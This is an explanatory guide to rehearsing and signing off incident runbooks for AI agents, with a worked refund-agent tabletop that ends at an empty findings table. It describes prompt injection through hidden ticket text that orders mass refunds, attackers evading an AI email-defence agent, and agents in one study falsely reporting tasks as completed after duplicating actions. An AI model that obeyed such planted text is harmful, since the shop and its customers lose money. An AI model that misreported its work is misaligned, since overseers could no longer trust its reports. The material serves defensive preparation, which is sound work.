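# Tabletop exercises and runbook sign-off for AI agents, before launch and after model or tool updates

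## What an agent's runbook contains and what signing it means

Before an organisation puts an AI agent into service, its staff write a runbook that lists the steps people will take if the agent fails. The people responsible test the runbook by talking through a failure together, and named people then sign it. When the agent changes, for instance because its model or one of its tools is updated, they review the runbook and sign it again.

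An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. An agent that books travel might search for flights, reserve a seat and email the traveller, without a person approving each step. The model accounts for only part of that behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four layers: the model, the harness (the software around the model), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. It warned that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too much access. Instructions and permissions also deserve separate entries in the runbook, because a team can change either one without changing anything else.

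| Part of the agent | What it is | How an outside supplier can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that picks each next step | The provider releases a new version or retires an old one |
| Instructions | The standing text that sets the agent's task and limits | Seldom; the team normally writes this text itself |
| Tools | The functions through which the agent reads from and acts on other systems | The company behind a system alters its interface |
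| Permissions | The accounts, keys and access rights that the agent holds | The company behind a system redefines what a key or role allows |
| Harness | The software that supplies instructions, runs tool calls and keeps logs | The vendor updates it, if the team bought or rents it |

A model version is one fixed release of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. A team that requests its model by alias may therefore get a different model without changing its own code. The tool API may also change without any change to the team's code. This is the interface through which the agent calls another system, including its names, fields, permissions, limits and error messages.

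*Design principles*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for agent builders, recommends treating prompts, tool catalogs, role definitions, model selections and policies like code, with versions, peer review, testing, staged rollout and rollback. This works for the parts a team controls, but not for changes a supplier makes behind an alias. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes model providers responsible for the model's robustness and leaves incident detection to the organisations that build on it. The company that has to notice the effect of a model change is therefore often not the company that made it.

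A harness can stop suiting the agent even if nobody changes it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that engineers build a harness on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

### Two documents with the same name

The runbook to be signed off contains the written steps that people follow to detect, stop, replace and restore a failing agent. Some teams also use the word "runbook" for the troubleshooting procedures an agent itself works through when, say, a server goes down. Confusing the two can hide a gap, since an agent may have excellent instructions while nobody on the night shift knows who is allowed to switch it off. AWS also recommends a "job description" for each agent, covering its purpose, stakeholders and success criteria, and treats this as separate from runbooks and escalation paths. The job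 description helps in judging whether an agent is misbehaving, but it contains no steps for stopping one.

### What goes into the runbook

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* is a detailed public template for runbooks meant for emergency ("break-glass") use. A team first lists every critical business process that depends on an agent and assesses what would happen if the agent were unavailable. It then ranks the processes by impact, so that those whose failure would stop the service get runbooks first.

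Each runbook also needs trigger conditions that define when people take over. AWS gives the examples "agent error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes" and "complete agent infrastructure unavailability for 5 minutes". With specific thresholds, the person on call doesn't have to argue about whether the problem is serious enough. AWS also wants automated alerts to name the condition that was met, so that the person can decide faster.

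After the triggers, the runbook lists the manual steps for doing the agent's work without the agent. AWS warns against procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out, because the plan fails when those people are away. It recommends cross-training and documentation that assumes no expertise. In separate guidance, AWS says that human operators may lose the skill to do a job once agents have done it for long enough. A manual step that was realistic at launch can therefore become unrealistic a year later, even if its wording hasn't changed.

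The runbook also lists the credentials staff need for the manual work and the primary and backup contacts. It gives expected completion times so that a manager can tell a slow recovery from a stuck one. It ends with the conditions for returning to automated operation. Teams may be tempted to leave these vague, but without clear conditions, staff under pressure to clear a backlog can restart the agent before anyone knows why it failed.

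AWS describes storing a runbook on infrastructure that fails along with the agent as the most common and most dangerous failure mode. If the runbook is on a wiki that depends on the same systems, for example, staff cannot open it during the outage. Teams can avoid this by keeping the runbook in a highly available location that does not depend on the agent and giving the people on call offline copies.

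AWS's list is strongest on outages, covering when to take over, how to do the work by hand and when to hand it back. It has no separate entry for containment, which means stopping further harm, for example by pausing the agent or revoking its credentials. Containment is the urgent part when an agent is still running and doing damage. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) draws on the work of the Amazon team Saul manages, which helps customers during security incidents. Saul reported that customers improvise containment and sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent halfway through a task corrupts data in downstream systems, and returning a model to an earlier version breaks services that depend on the newer one. His slides don't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and his remedy takes little work. He recommends writing down beforehand,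 for each component, the containment options, what each would cost the business, and who has the authority to accept that cost.

According to Saul, AI systems create service accounts, keys and access tokens that never appear in the inventories incident responders use. Responders need to find an agent's key before they can revoke it. In CoSAI's sample division of roles for taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, an AI engineer carries it out, the legal team advises, and communications staff are notified.

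### Tabletops, drills and full-scale exercises

The practice has two older sources. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), taught federal agencies to rehearse their contingency and incident-response plans. Formal acceptance before taking charge comes from software operations. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes how the company's site reliability engineers, who keep large services running, take on a service only after a Production Readiness Review. One to three engineers study the service against a checklist, which covers such things as whether updates hit too much of the system at once and whether someone gets an alert when user requests fail. They agree on improvements with its developers, train the team that will run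 it, and hand over responsibility in stages. This account comes from the original edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company's engineers have since completely rewritten, with new material on the impact of AI.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the responsible people talk through a failure without touching live systems. In the guide by Grance and colleagues, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions while a data collector records what people say. The facilitator can add new information, called injects, such as "the backup contact is on leave". A session lasts two to eight hours. A debrief follows immediately, then a written after-action report, which the person in charge of the plan uses to make corrections. Senior managers and operators meet separately first, because they have different responsibilities, and later together. The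 guide also recommends short scenarios, because participants tend to spend their time picking apart long ones.

In a drill, people carry out the runbook's steps, usually outside production. Grance and colleagues call this a functional exercise in their NIST guide. They use "full-scale" for a functional exercise that covers every element of a plan, whereas TechTarget's *CISO's guide*, written for heads of information security, uses it for simulated attacks on production systems. Both are larger and more realistic than an ordinary drill.

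Suppose an agent has begun emailing customers the wrong invoices. In a tabletop exercise, an engineer says she would revoke the agent's key, and a colleague from finance asks whether she is allowed to. In a drill, she revokes a key in a test copy of the system and finds out whether the agent stops or keeps working through a second key that nobody had listed. A full-scale exercise adds the support desk, the lawyers and the press office, all working at the same time.

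AWS recommends a tabletop every quarter, to catch outdated references and missing steps, and a full drill twice a year in a non-production environment. It overstates what the drill can do by saying it catches "everything tabletop exercises miss". A drill can expose an expired password or a ten-minute step that takes forty, but a test environment lacks the live data, customers and strain of a real failure. TechTarget cautions that people who perform well in tests may not do so in an actual attack. CoSAI also recommends quarterly tabletops, with changing scenarios and participants from several departments, and adds technical drills in which teams measure their response times. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* places tabletop walkthroughs of runbooks at level three of its five-level maturity scale, one level below end-to-end drills.

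### What is different about agents

Ordinary software fails too, and much of the above would suit a payroll system. Agents add three difficulties.

CoSAI's advice on investigating incidents notes that a model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and instructions. Investigators therefore need the raw outputs from the logs, because running the agent again may not reproduce the failure. A successful rehearsal is also limited evidence, since the agent may fail in another way next time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that agents are harder to evaluate because they work over many turns, changing the state of other systems and adapting to intermediate results. For these reasons, a runbook's triggers are better defined by effects, such as payments above a limit or deleted records, than by one particular wrong answer.

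Many failures produce no error message. According to AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations*, an agent can finish its work with no exceptions or failed calls and still give incorrect output, enter a loop or take an action nobody intended. The article promotes a paid support service and may overstate the weaknesses of existing methods, but the technical point holds. If an agent sends every invoice to the wrong customer and the mail server accepts each email, the error rate stays at zero and never reaches the 50% in AWS's own example of a trigger. The article also lists behavioural drift from model updates, with no change in the code, as a problem specific to agents. It recommends running a fixed set of test tasks on a schedule, counting tool calls per session, checking the quality of outputs and setting cost alarms. A runbook needs triggers based on checks like these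 as well as triggers for outages.

Agents can also do harm faster than people can respond. Exposure is the expected loss between the start of a failure and its containment. Where the damage is steady, it equals the loss per minute multiplied by the minutes until someone or something stops the agent. If an agent performs one harmful action every second and its monitor waits 15 minutes before raising the alarm, it has performed 900 harmful actions when the alert goes out. It performs 600 more if the person on call needs ten minutes to act, and faster staff can reduce that second number only a little. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends automatic cutoffs and warns that purely manual recovery scales poorly. The cutoffs can be hard limits on tool calls, spending and session length. Without them, AWS observes, a looping agent runs until it hits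 a timeout or somebody notices the bill. Where such limits exist, the human steps often begin after the agent has stopped, when people confirm that it has, find out what it did and take over its work.

### What the signature covers

Sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance that a specified agent may run under a specified runbook. The signer accepts a level of risk and a plan for limiting it, but does not guarantee that the agent will work. The record must therefore identify the agent in enough detail, including its model version and tools, that someone can later tell whether the same agent is still running.

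An engineer can vouch that the runbook's steps work, but usually has no authority to accept the consequences of halting a business process. That decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the process, which is why Saul wants engineers and business owners together at the tabletop exercise. AWS's emergency-runbook guidance calls for exercises and up-to-date contacts, but doesn't call for a signature. Google's review is a closer precedent for sign-off because a team takes responsibility for a service only after examining it and training to run it.

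That precedent is hard to follow each time an agent changes. Under Google's original process, two or three reliability engineers typically spent two or three quarters bringing one service under their care. Google expected services to keep changing afterwards and relied on the responsible team to review new changes. An agent's team may receive no change to review. For example, a runbook may include a rollback, a return to an earlier working version, that names the model version to restore. If the provider retires that version, the team can no longer carry out the step, even though the runbook's text and signatures are unchanged.

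To address this, people re-sign the runbook after a change, which means reviewing it and recording a new sign-off for the changed agent. Older guidance only partly covers this. Grance and colleagues call for a new tabletop periodically, and after organisational changes or updates to the plan, but a new model behind an alias changes neither the organisation nor the plan. A quarterly schedule can also leave a gap of almost three months before the next discussion if the model changes the day after a tabletop. AWS asks for a documented workflow for every agent change, with approvals that depend on technical scope and business impact, but a team can start that workflow only for a change it knows about.

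## The US government's AI tabletop exercises of 2024

In 2024 the US government ran two tabletop exercises on security incidents involving AI systems. They were far larger than the tabletop a team holds before signing its runbook, and they rehearsed cooperation between companies and agencies rather than the steps for stopping a team's own agent. They are still worth studying because the organisers published the objectives, one of the scenarios, and the resulting guidance.

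The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, ran both exercises through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which companies and government bodies plan together for cyber attacks. The first took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA reported that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part, as did smaller AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The government participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part and that cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

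Scale AI, which had taken part in the Reston exercise, hosted a second one later that year. The second exercise included organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure, alongside those that build and protect AI systems. CISA later said that about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, which suggests that the second was roughly twice as large as the first.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four main objectives: to explore what information participants could share about an incident, examine how companies respond when an AI incident unfolds in several stages, find weaknesses in response plans, and assess what government and industry need to work together. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that the participants also needed a common vocabulary. "AI incident" could mean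 a threat to an AI system or to a system created by an AI. If companies use the term differently, one may fail to report an event that another would consider urgent.

### An attack on an email defence agent

CISA gave reporters few details at first, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described as standard practice for tabletops. CISA later published the Reston scenario. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), the exercise had three modules, and in the imagined attack hackers got past an AI defence agent that an organisation had customised for its email system.

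If attackers evade an agent that guards a system, the organisation loses its protection and perhaps its warning as well, because that agent would normally raise the alarm. Customisation can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the organisation built its agent on another company's model, its staff may not know at first whether the attackers exploited the organisation's own changes or a weakness in the model. A weakness in the model could also affect other customers, and someone would need to warn them. This helps to explain why CISA put so much weight on sharing information.

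WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* encouraged members of the US water sector's information-sharing centre to consider using the scenario in their own exercises. CISA's document supplies injects, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes" for each module, but a company would still have to narrow the questions to its own system. The following three injects, which are not CISA's wording, illustrate how it could do that.

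The facilitator begins by announcing that an employee has received a fraudulent invoice, although the email agent's dashboard shows a normal morning. The facilitator then asks how the participants would find out how many other messages got through. If they all turn to the dashboard, they are relying on the failed agent for their evidence. A better answer is to check a separate record, such as the mail server's logs, and to name someone with access to it.

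The group then learns from the logs that the agent has been releasing suspicious messages since the previous night. The facilitator asks what the group will do with the agent now and who has to agree. Switching it off could let all mail through unfiltered or stop mail altogether, depending on how the engineers connected it. The group may discover that its runbook gives nobody the authority to choose between those outcomes, or that it contains no workable way to filter mail by hand.

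In the last inject, the model's supplier asks for the agent's instructions and recent outputs. The participants have to decide what they can send, given that the records contain employees' private correspondence. An engineer may be willing to send everything immediately, while the legal team wants a week to review it. If the contract with the supplier doesn't cover such requests, the group can settle the terms before launch. This discussion is the closest to CISA's objectives, but a team with one agent would probably learn more from the first two.

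### From the exercises to the playbook

The Reston exercise produced at least one modest but useful result. Romans told Axios that it had helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. A team that runs an agent on another company's model also needs a contact at that company who will answer at night, and it can check that contact in a few minutes.

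CISA used what it had learned to draft a playbook, and participants in the second exercise tested the draft. CISA published the final *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook offers AI providers, developers and adopters guidance on voluntarily sharing information with CISA and its partners. It also sets out what CISA may do with the information it receives, which matters to a company deciding whether to share any.

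It is hard to tell how much the exercises changed the playbook. When CISA announced it, the agency said that the exercises had shaped and refined it, but didn't identify any passage it had rewritten because of them. CISA's public description of the playbook did change. In June 2024 it planned an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to help coordinate the response to incidents. The published title dropped the word "incident", and the January announcement put voluntary sharing first and covered vulnerabilities as well as incidents. The exercises may have caused this change of emphasis, but CISA could also have had other reasons.

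One participant, Lucas, doubted in *Thoughts* that information sharing was a precise enough problem to work on. He praised how CISA ran the exercise and wanted more of them, but argued that organisers should first establish what information each organisation lacks and why others withhold it. A single group can contain competitors, customers and suppliers, who may already have a channel for sharing information but avoid it because they think the risks outweigh the benefits. Lucas's objection also applies to the playbook, since a voluntary procedure helps a willing company more than a reluctant one. He also questioned whether AI incidents needed separate treatment, and expected existing procedures in fields such as finance and healthcare to adapt.

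CISA promised regular updates to the playbook, but much of the federal work on AI incidents has since moved to NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported in October 2026 that the three agencies had issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. In November, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST published the results of a workshop on managing AI incidents, where participants had discussed tabletops about failing agents. NIST now plans a community of organisations that could use tabletops to find gaps in guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* noted that the plan sets no deadlines.

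### In-Q-Tel's one-hour role-play

Few teams could assemble 50 experts for an afternoon, but In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) gives an example in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that officials are using to judge whether a video is genuine. A mistake could have grave geopolitical consequences. Participants must decide what to do while the tool is still running and nobody yet knows how wrong its results are.

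This scenario needs no hacker, unlike the one in Reston. Brennen, who leads applied research at In-Q-Tel, cited a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. The figure needs some caution because the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies began deploying language-model agents widely, and because organisations may keep successful attacks out of the news. Even so, a team that rehearses only attacks would be ignoring failures that involve no attacker, which made up most of this record.

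Like Saul, Brennen wants organisations to plan containment before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and staff need to know what to do with the system meanwhile. She also wants incident policies to cover whether to observe a misbehaving system or intervene. Observation can help investigators understand the failure, but it allows further harm. A one-hour exercise is long enough to find out whether participants agree on that choice. It is probably too short to follow an incident from detection to recovery, so a team using this format would do better to examine one decision at a time.

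NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, list In-Q-Tel's guidebook among existing resources. This shows that the format has official attention, but not whether participants respond better afterwards.

### Evidence that tabletops improve response

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether tabletops make people better at stopping a failing AI agent. Organisers of cyber exercises more often report participants' opinions of the exercise. In March 2022 CISA ran Cyber Storm VIII, a four-day simulation of a crisis affecting national infrastructure. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023), participants found that it taught them things relevant to real incidents. They were well placed to judge whether the scenario was realistic, but they could not yet know whether they would respond faster next time.

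Cytactic (2026), a company that sells incident simulations as a replacement for traditional tabletops, presents findings from a 2025 report on cyber incident handling as a failure of tabletops. In the report, 41% of security leaders said their last incident had shown them to be far less ready than they expected, and 57% had met scenarios they had never rehearsed. The figures Cytactic gives don't compare organisations that held tabletops with those that didn't, so they don't show whether tabletops help. The same report found that 80% of leaders thought their teams lacked practice, which could also be an argument for holding more tabletops.

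A fair test would need two groups of similar teams, one that talked through its runbook in a tabletop and one that spent the same time reading it. Some weeks later, both would face the same unannounced failure in a test environment. Observers who didn't know which group each team was in would record the minutes to containment and any wrong steps. The failure would have to differ from the one in the tabletop, because otherwise the first group might only be remembering its answers. As an invented example, if a failing agent cost its owner $200 a minute, and the tabletop teams contained it in 12 minutes on average while the others took 20, the exercise would have reduced the average loss from $4,000 to $2,400. An organisation could then compare that saving with the cost of the staff time.

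Some tabletop findings need no such trial. If an inject calls for switching off the agent and nobody in the room can name a person with the authority to do it, the gap is real whether or not tabletops improve performance in general. The person signing the runbook can therefore treat a gap as a reason to withhold the signature. Finding no gaps is weak evidence that the runbook works, since the participants may all be confidently describing a step that will fail.

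### Criticisms of the method

A facilitator usually has an answer in mind, and participants can often guess it. CISA's list of desired outcomes could make this worse if a facilitator steered the discussion towards each one, because participants would then give the right answers without revealing what they would have done alone. In *Incident Response Tabletop Exercises*, Albright (2025) advises against leading questions and yes-or-no questions. A facilitator who asks "What do you do now?" instead of "Would you revoke the agent's key?" can find out whether participants remember the key. A list of outcomes is still useful if the facilitator keeps it private, because the evaluator can mark afterwards which points the group reached without help.

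Obstacles make guessing harder too. In an article on choosing scenarios, Billy Hurley reported that the consultant Betsy Soehren Jones uses injects as mundane as the chief information officer getting stuck in a lift. That inject would quickly show whether a runbook depends on one person. Obstacles should still be plausible for the organisation.

Another complaint is that many exercises have no measurable purpose. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, said that people who hold a tabletop just because they heard it was a good idea end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients what problem they want to test before he designs anything. A white paper from the response-software company CYGNVS recommends setting success criteria in advance, such as response time and whether people escalate to the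 right person.

By that standard, CISA's objectives were loose, because no discussion could clearly fail to "explore" or "examine" a topic. That was reasonable for companies and agencies that were meeting partly to find out what they needed from one another, but it would be a poor basis for signing off a runbook. Before launch, a team could instead require participants to name, within five minutes and without help, who can stop the agent and who replaces that person during leave. If they answered wrongly, the team would correct the runbook before anyone signed it.

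Organisers can also invite too narrow a group. Livesay (2024), in *Former National Security Council official calls for expansion of incident preparation process*, quoted Nicole Tisdale's objection that many tabletops consist mainly of technical people, although real emergencies involve many others. Tisdale wanted community leaders and emergency responders to take part. A company testing its agent is most likely to leave out the people who would do the agent's work by hand. They may know that the manual procedure in the runbook takes twice as long as the engineers assume. A larger group makes the session harder to run, and Albright warns facilitators not to let one or two people dominate it.

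The most serious criticism is that talking about a step can make people confident without showing that they can carry it out. Cytactic argues that teams in a tabletop discuss decisions but don't execute them, so coordination problems surface only in a real incident. The company has a product to sell, but the limitation is real. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu, an executive at the security vendor AttackIQ, suggests using tabletops more narrowly, to clarify responsibilities before hands-on exercises test the response. In her example, a security team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. A tabletop can find that gap with little effort, so the drill can focus on the technical steps.

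Hsu also warns that closing a ticket proves only that someone completed a task, so teams should repeat the relevant test after a correction. CoSN's *Facilitating Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* (2025), guidance from an association for school technology leaders, similarly recommends giving each gap an owner and scheduling another exercise to check the improvements. Albright distinguishes a statement of completion, which gives the date, duration, attendees and scenario, from an after-action report, which contains findings and recommendations. The statement shows that a meeting took place, but a signer also needs the findings, the name of the person who corrected each one, and the result of the follow-up test.

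## A worked tabletop for a refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop is about to launch an agent that reads support tickets and issues refunds through a payments tool. The shop expects the agent to issue 120 refunds an hour, day and night, at $45 on average. Its engineers have drafted a runbook, and the people responsible hold a tabletop exercise before anyone signs it.

### Preparation

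A facilitator from another team leads the discussion and a data collector takes notes. The participants are:

- the agent's owner, who manages support operations
- an engineer from the on-call rota
- the leader of the night support shift, whose staff would process refunds by hand
- the payments manager
- a security engineer

The on-call engineer didn't help write the runbook, so she is likely to notice steps that only its author would understand. Grance and colleagues would have managers and operators meet separately first, but this shop has too few people for two sessions.

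Everyone keeps the runbook open because the exercise tests the document, not people's memories. If a participant gives a good answer that isn't in the runbook, the data collector records it as a missing step.

The shop sets its pass criteria beforehand. The runbook passes only if the participants can do four things for every inject, within five minutes and without help:

- say who notices the failure, and from what signal
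- name someone on duty who may stop the agent, and find the exact command
- confirm from the access list that this person holds the permission the command needs
- say what customers get while the agent is off

The fifth criterion is financial. The payments manager will accept a loss of up to $1,000 from a single failure, and the shop estimates the loss with this formula:

> exposure = actions per hour × share wrong × loss per wrong action × hours to containment

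For planning, the shop assumes a failure in which 30% of refunds go to customers who aren't owed one and none of the money is recovered. The shop then loses 120 × 0.30 × $45 = $1,620 an hour, or $27 a minute, and reaches the limit after 37 minutes.

### Wrong refunds with no error message

The facilitator announces that since 23:00 the agent has been refunding customers who only asked where their parcel was. The payments tool has accepted every call. The engineer reads the runbook's triggers and finds that none applies, because they all depend on error rates or outages. The payments manager says her team would notice at 09:00, when it compares the night's refunds with the returns. By then the agent would have been failing for ten hours and lost $16,200.

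The group therefore designs a new trigger. An automatic check will look for a matching return, cancellation or lost-parcel report for each refund, and will page the on-call engineer when five of the last 30 refunds have no match. A single unmatched refund can't trigger the page, because staff sometimes approve goodwill refunds that match no record. If 30% of refunds are wrong, the fifth wrong one comes after about 17 refunds on average, or a little over eight minutes.

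This check would usually miss a slower failure. If only 5% of refunds were wrong, the last 30 would typically contain one or two wrong ones, and the agent would lose $270 an hour. The night-shift leader offers to have someone review 40 refunds every three hours. If the first review caught the failure and the engineer needed another 25 minutes to stop the agent, the loss would be about $920. But a sample of 40 would contain no wrong refunds about one time in eight, so the group records this as a risk that somebody has to accept.

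The engineer is allowed to stop the agent, but her only instruction is "disable the agent". She can't tell whether that means ending the program, removing its refund tool or revoking its payments key. A published Microsoft incident workflow gives the exact command, `agt kill --agent <DID> --reason INCIDENT`, where `<DID>` identifies the agent. The shop prefers to disable only the refund tool, so the agent could still read and answer tickets. CoSAI lists disabling tools as a way to contain an agent. The group writes the exact command for this into the runbook, and the data collector checks the access list to confirm that the engineer is allowed to run it.

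Customers who request a refund in the meantime will get a message promising that a person will decide before the end of the next working day. The payments manager decides not to ask wrongly refunded customers for the money back, which fits the formula's assumption that the shop recovers nothing.

### A payments timeout that causes repeated calls

Next, the payments provider slows down. The agent's refund calls time out, and the agent retries them. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) explain in *RetryBench* that a call that times out may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without the result being visible yet. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that if the call succeeded, a retry duplicates it.

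The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller sends with a request so that the provider carries out the request only once. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with the same key and the same details within 24 hours. After that, they should find out what happened instead of retrying, because Stripe may have deleted the old key and a new key can start a second operation. PayPal warns that some of its interfaces don't support its version of the key. The engineer therefore has to check whether the shop's payments tool sends a key with each refund and reuses it for every retry.

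Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this problem by running 25,930 episodes with nine models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and these models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Giving every action an idempotency key cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

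These rates don't transfer directly to refunds, since Li's simulated billing service treats a repeated refund as harmless. Real providers offer similar protection for full refunds. Adyen, by default, doesn't let refunds total more than the customer paid. But a partial refund can still be paid more than once. A customer owed $45 on a $150 order could receive it three times without reaching the cap. For this reason, Clearpay tells merchants to reuse the request ID when they retry a partial refund.

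In the worst case, every refund is partial, the agent repeats each call once, and the provider carries out both. The agent then issues 240 refunds an hour, half of them wrong, and the shop loses $90 a minute. The shop had copied its trigger from AWS's guidance, which is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. By the time it fired, the loss would be $1,350. No one on call could keep this failure under the limit, so the group asks for the payments tool to automatically refuse a second refund on any order until a person approves it.

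Nobody would notice the failure from the agent's reports. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an action. The group therefore chooses to monitor the number of refunds per order in the provider's records. Adyen recommends webhooks, automatic messages from the provider's servers, to track missing responses. The engineer must also find out whether any software beneath the agent retries automatically. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

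The on-call engineer can stop further calls with the command from the first inject, but she can't recall refunds already in progress. The night shift would then start processing refunds by hand, and its leader realises that her staff could create a duplicate just as the agent did. She adds a step telling them to look up each order in the provider's records first, and not to issue a refund if the outcome is unclear. Those customers will hear that the shop is confirming their refund with the payments provider.

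### An instruction hidden in a ticket

In the third inject, a customer complains about a broken lamp. The ticket ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund every order on the account. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists tickets among the texts that can carry it. The engineer expects the model to ignore the instruction, but the facilitator doesn't accept that as an answer. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

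If the customer has eleven old orders, the new returns check would page the engineer after the fifth refund, but it would miss an attacker who asked for only two. The security engineer proposes that the payments tool accept a refund only for the order attached to the ticket, so that the hidden text can't trigger refunds for the others, though an attacker could still get a refund for the lamp.

The security engineer also wants to leave the agent running for a while, to see whether other tickets contain the same text. The payments manager wants it off immediately. Disabling only the refund tool satisfies both, because the agent keeps reading tickets but can't pay anyone. The access list shows that the security engineer can't run the command herself, so the runbook needs a step for her to call the on-call engineer. Other customers get the same message as in the first inject. The group decides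 not to accuse the sender, since someone else may have taken over the account.

The night-shift leader then says that she would delete the ticket. That would remove the best evidence of what happened, and the runbook has no instruction against it. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Runbook* (2026) recommends preserving records within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. The shop draws up this list:

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
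|---|---|
| The ticket, the agent's instructions and everything else the model received | What prompted the refunds |
| The model's outputs and every tool call, with details, replies and times | What the agent did, and in what order |
| The exact model version and its settings | Which model was running |
| Versions of the instructions, tool definitions and harness, with recent changes | Whether a change caused the failure |
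| The key the agent used and the person who authorised it | What the agent was allowed to do |
| Orders and refunds before and after the failure | Who received money and how much |

Much of this list follows *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which also recommends that companies record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. According to tianpan.co, the shop may never learn which model version was running if it requests the model by an alias. The list leaves out the model's private reasoning because, according to SC Media, most production systems don't expose it. SC Media recommends recording what information the agent had at each step, what it chose to do and what came back.

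The shop disables the refund tool first, copies the records second, and only then lets anyone restart or reset anything. CoSAI advises responders to copy the evidence before containing the incident, but the agent would keep losing $27 a minute while they did so. Disabling the tool destroys very little evidence, whereas restarting the agent or clearing its memory can destroy a lot.

Keeping these records creates a privacy risk because tickets contain names, addresses and complaints. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping such logs and treating them as archives of sensitive data. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company can extend if an investigation needs more time.

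### The owner is away

The final inject returns to wrong refunds, but now it is 02:17 and the agent's owner is on a flight. The draft requires his approval before anyone stops the agent, and it lists no deputy. A different engineer is on call this week, from a team that has never worked on the agent.

The time comes from a scenario in Pan's *The Agent Runbook Your Incident Commander Could Not Execute*. An engineer opens the runbook on a phone at 02:17 and finds that the logs require membership of another team's workspace and the rollback requires another team's permission. Working out whom to contact and waking someone who can help takes 90 minutes. Pan doesn't show how often this happens, but a company can check with little effort whether it could happen there.

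The check has four steps:

1. The author of the runbook labels each step with the permission it requires.
2. A script takes the current rota from the paging system and each person's permissions from the system that manages logins.
3. The script compares the two and rejects the runbook if anyone on the rota lacks a permission.
4. The team then grants the permission, rewrites the step, or gives it to a different rota.

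The data collector compares the shop's on-call rota with the access list and finds that only four of the six engineers can disable the refund tool. Each engineer is on call for a week at a time, so in two weeks out of six, nobody on duty could stop the agent. The engineer in the first inject happened to be one of the four.

Giving everyone permanent broad access would create a different risk. Pan suggests a narrow emergency control that alerts the responsible team whenever someone uses it. For example, the control could restore an earlier version but not install a new one. The shop decides to build a switch that can only disable the refund tool. Any on-call engineer may use it without asking, but turning the tool back on requires both the owner and the payments manager. Pan runs the permission check when someone edits the runbook. The shop will also run it whenever the rota or the permissions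 change.

With the agent off, the two people on the night shift can each process 12 refunds an hour. Together they handle 24 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 96 an hour. After five hours, 480 customers are waiting. Clearing the backlog would take 40 hours of staff time, so the night-shift leader asks for day staff to help. Without them, the shop couldn't keep its promise to decide by the end of the next working day.

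### Turning findings into edits

The draft fails several criteria, so nobody signs it. The data collector writes up the findings, and each becomes an edit with an owner and a way to test it.

| Finding | Edit | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
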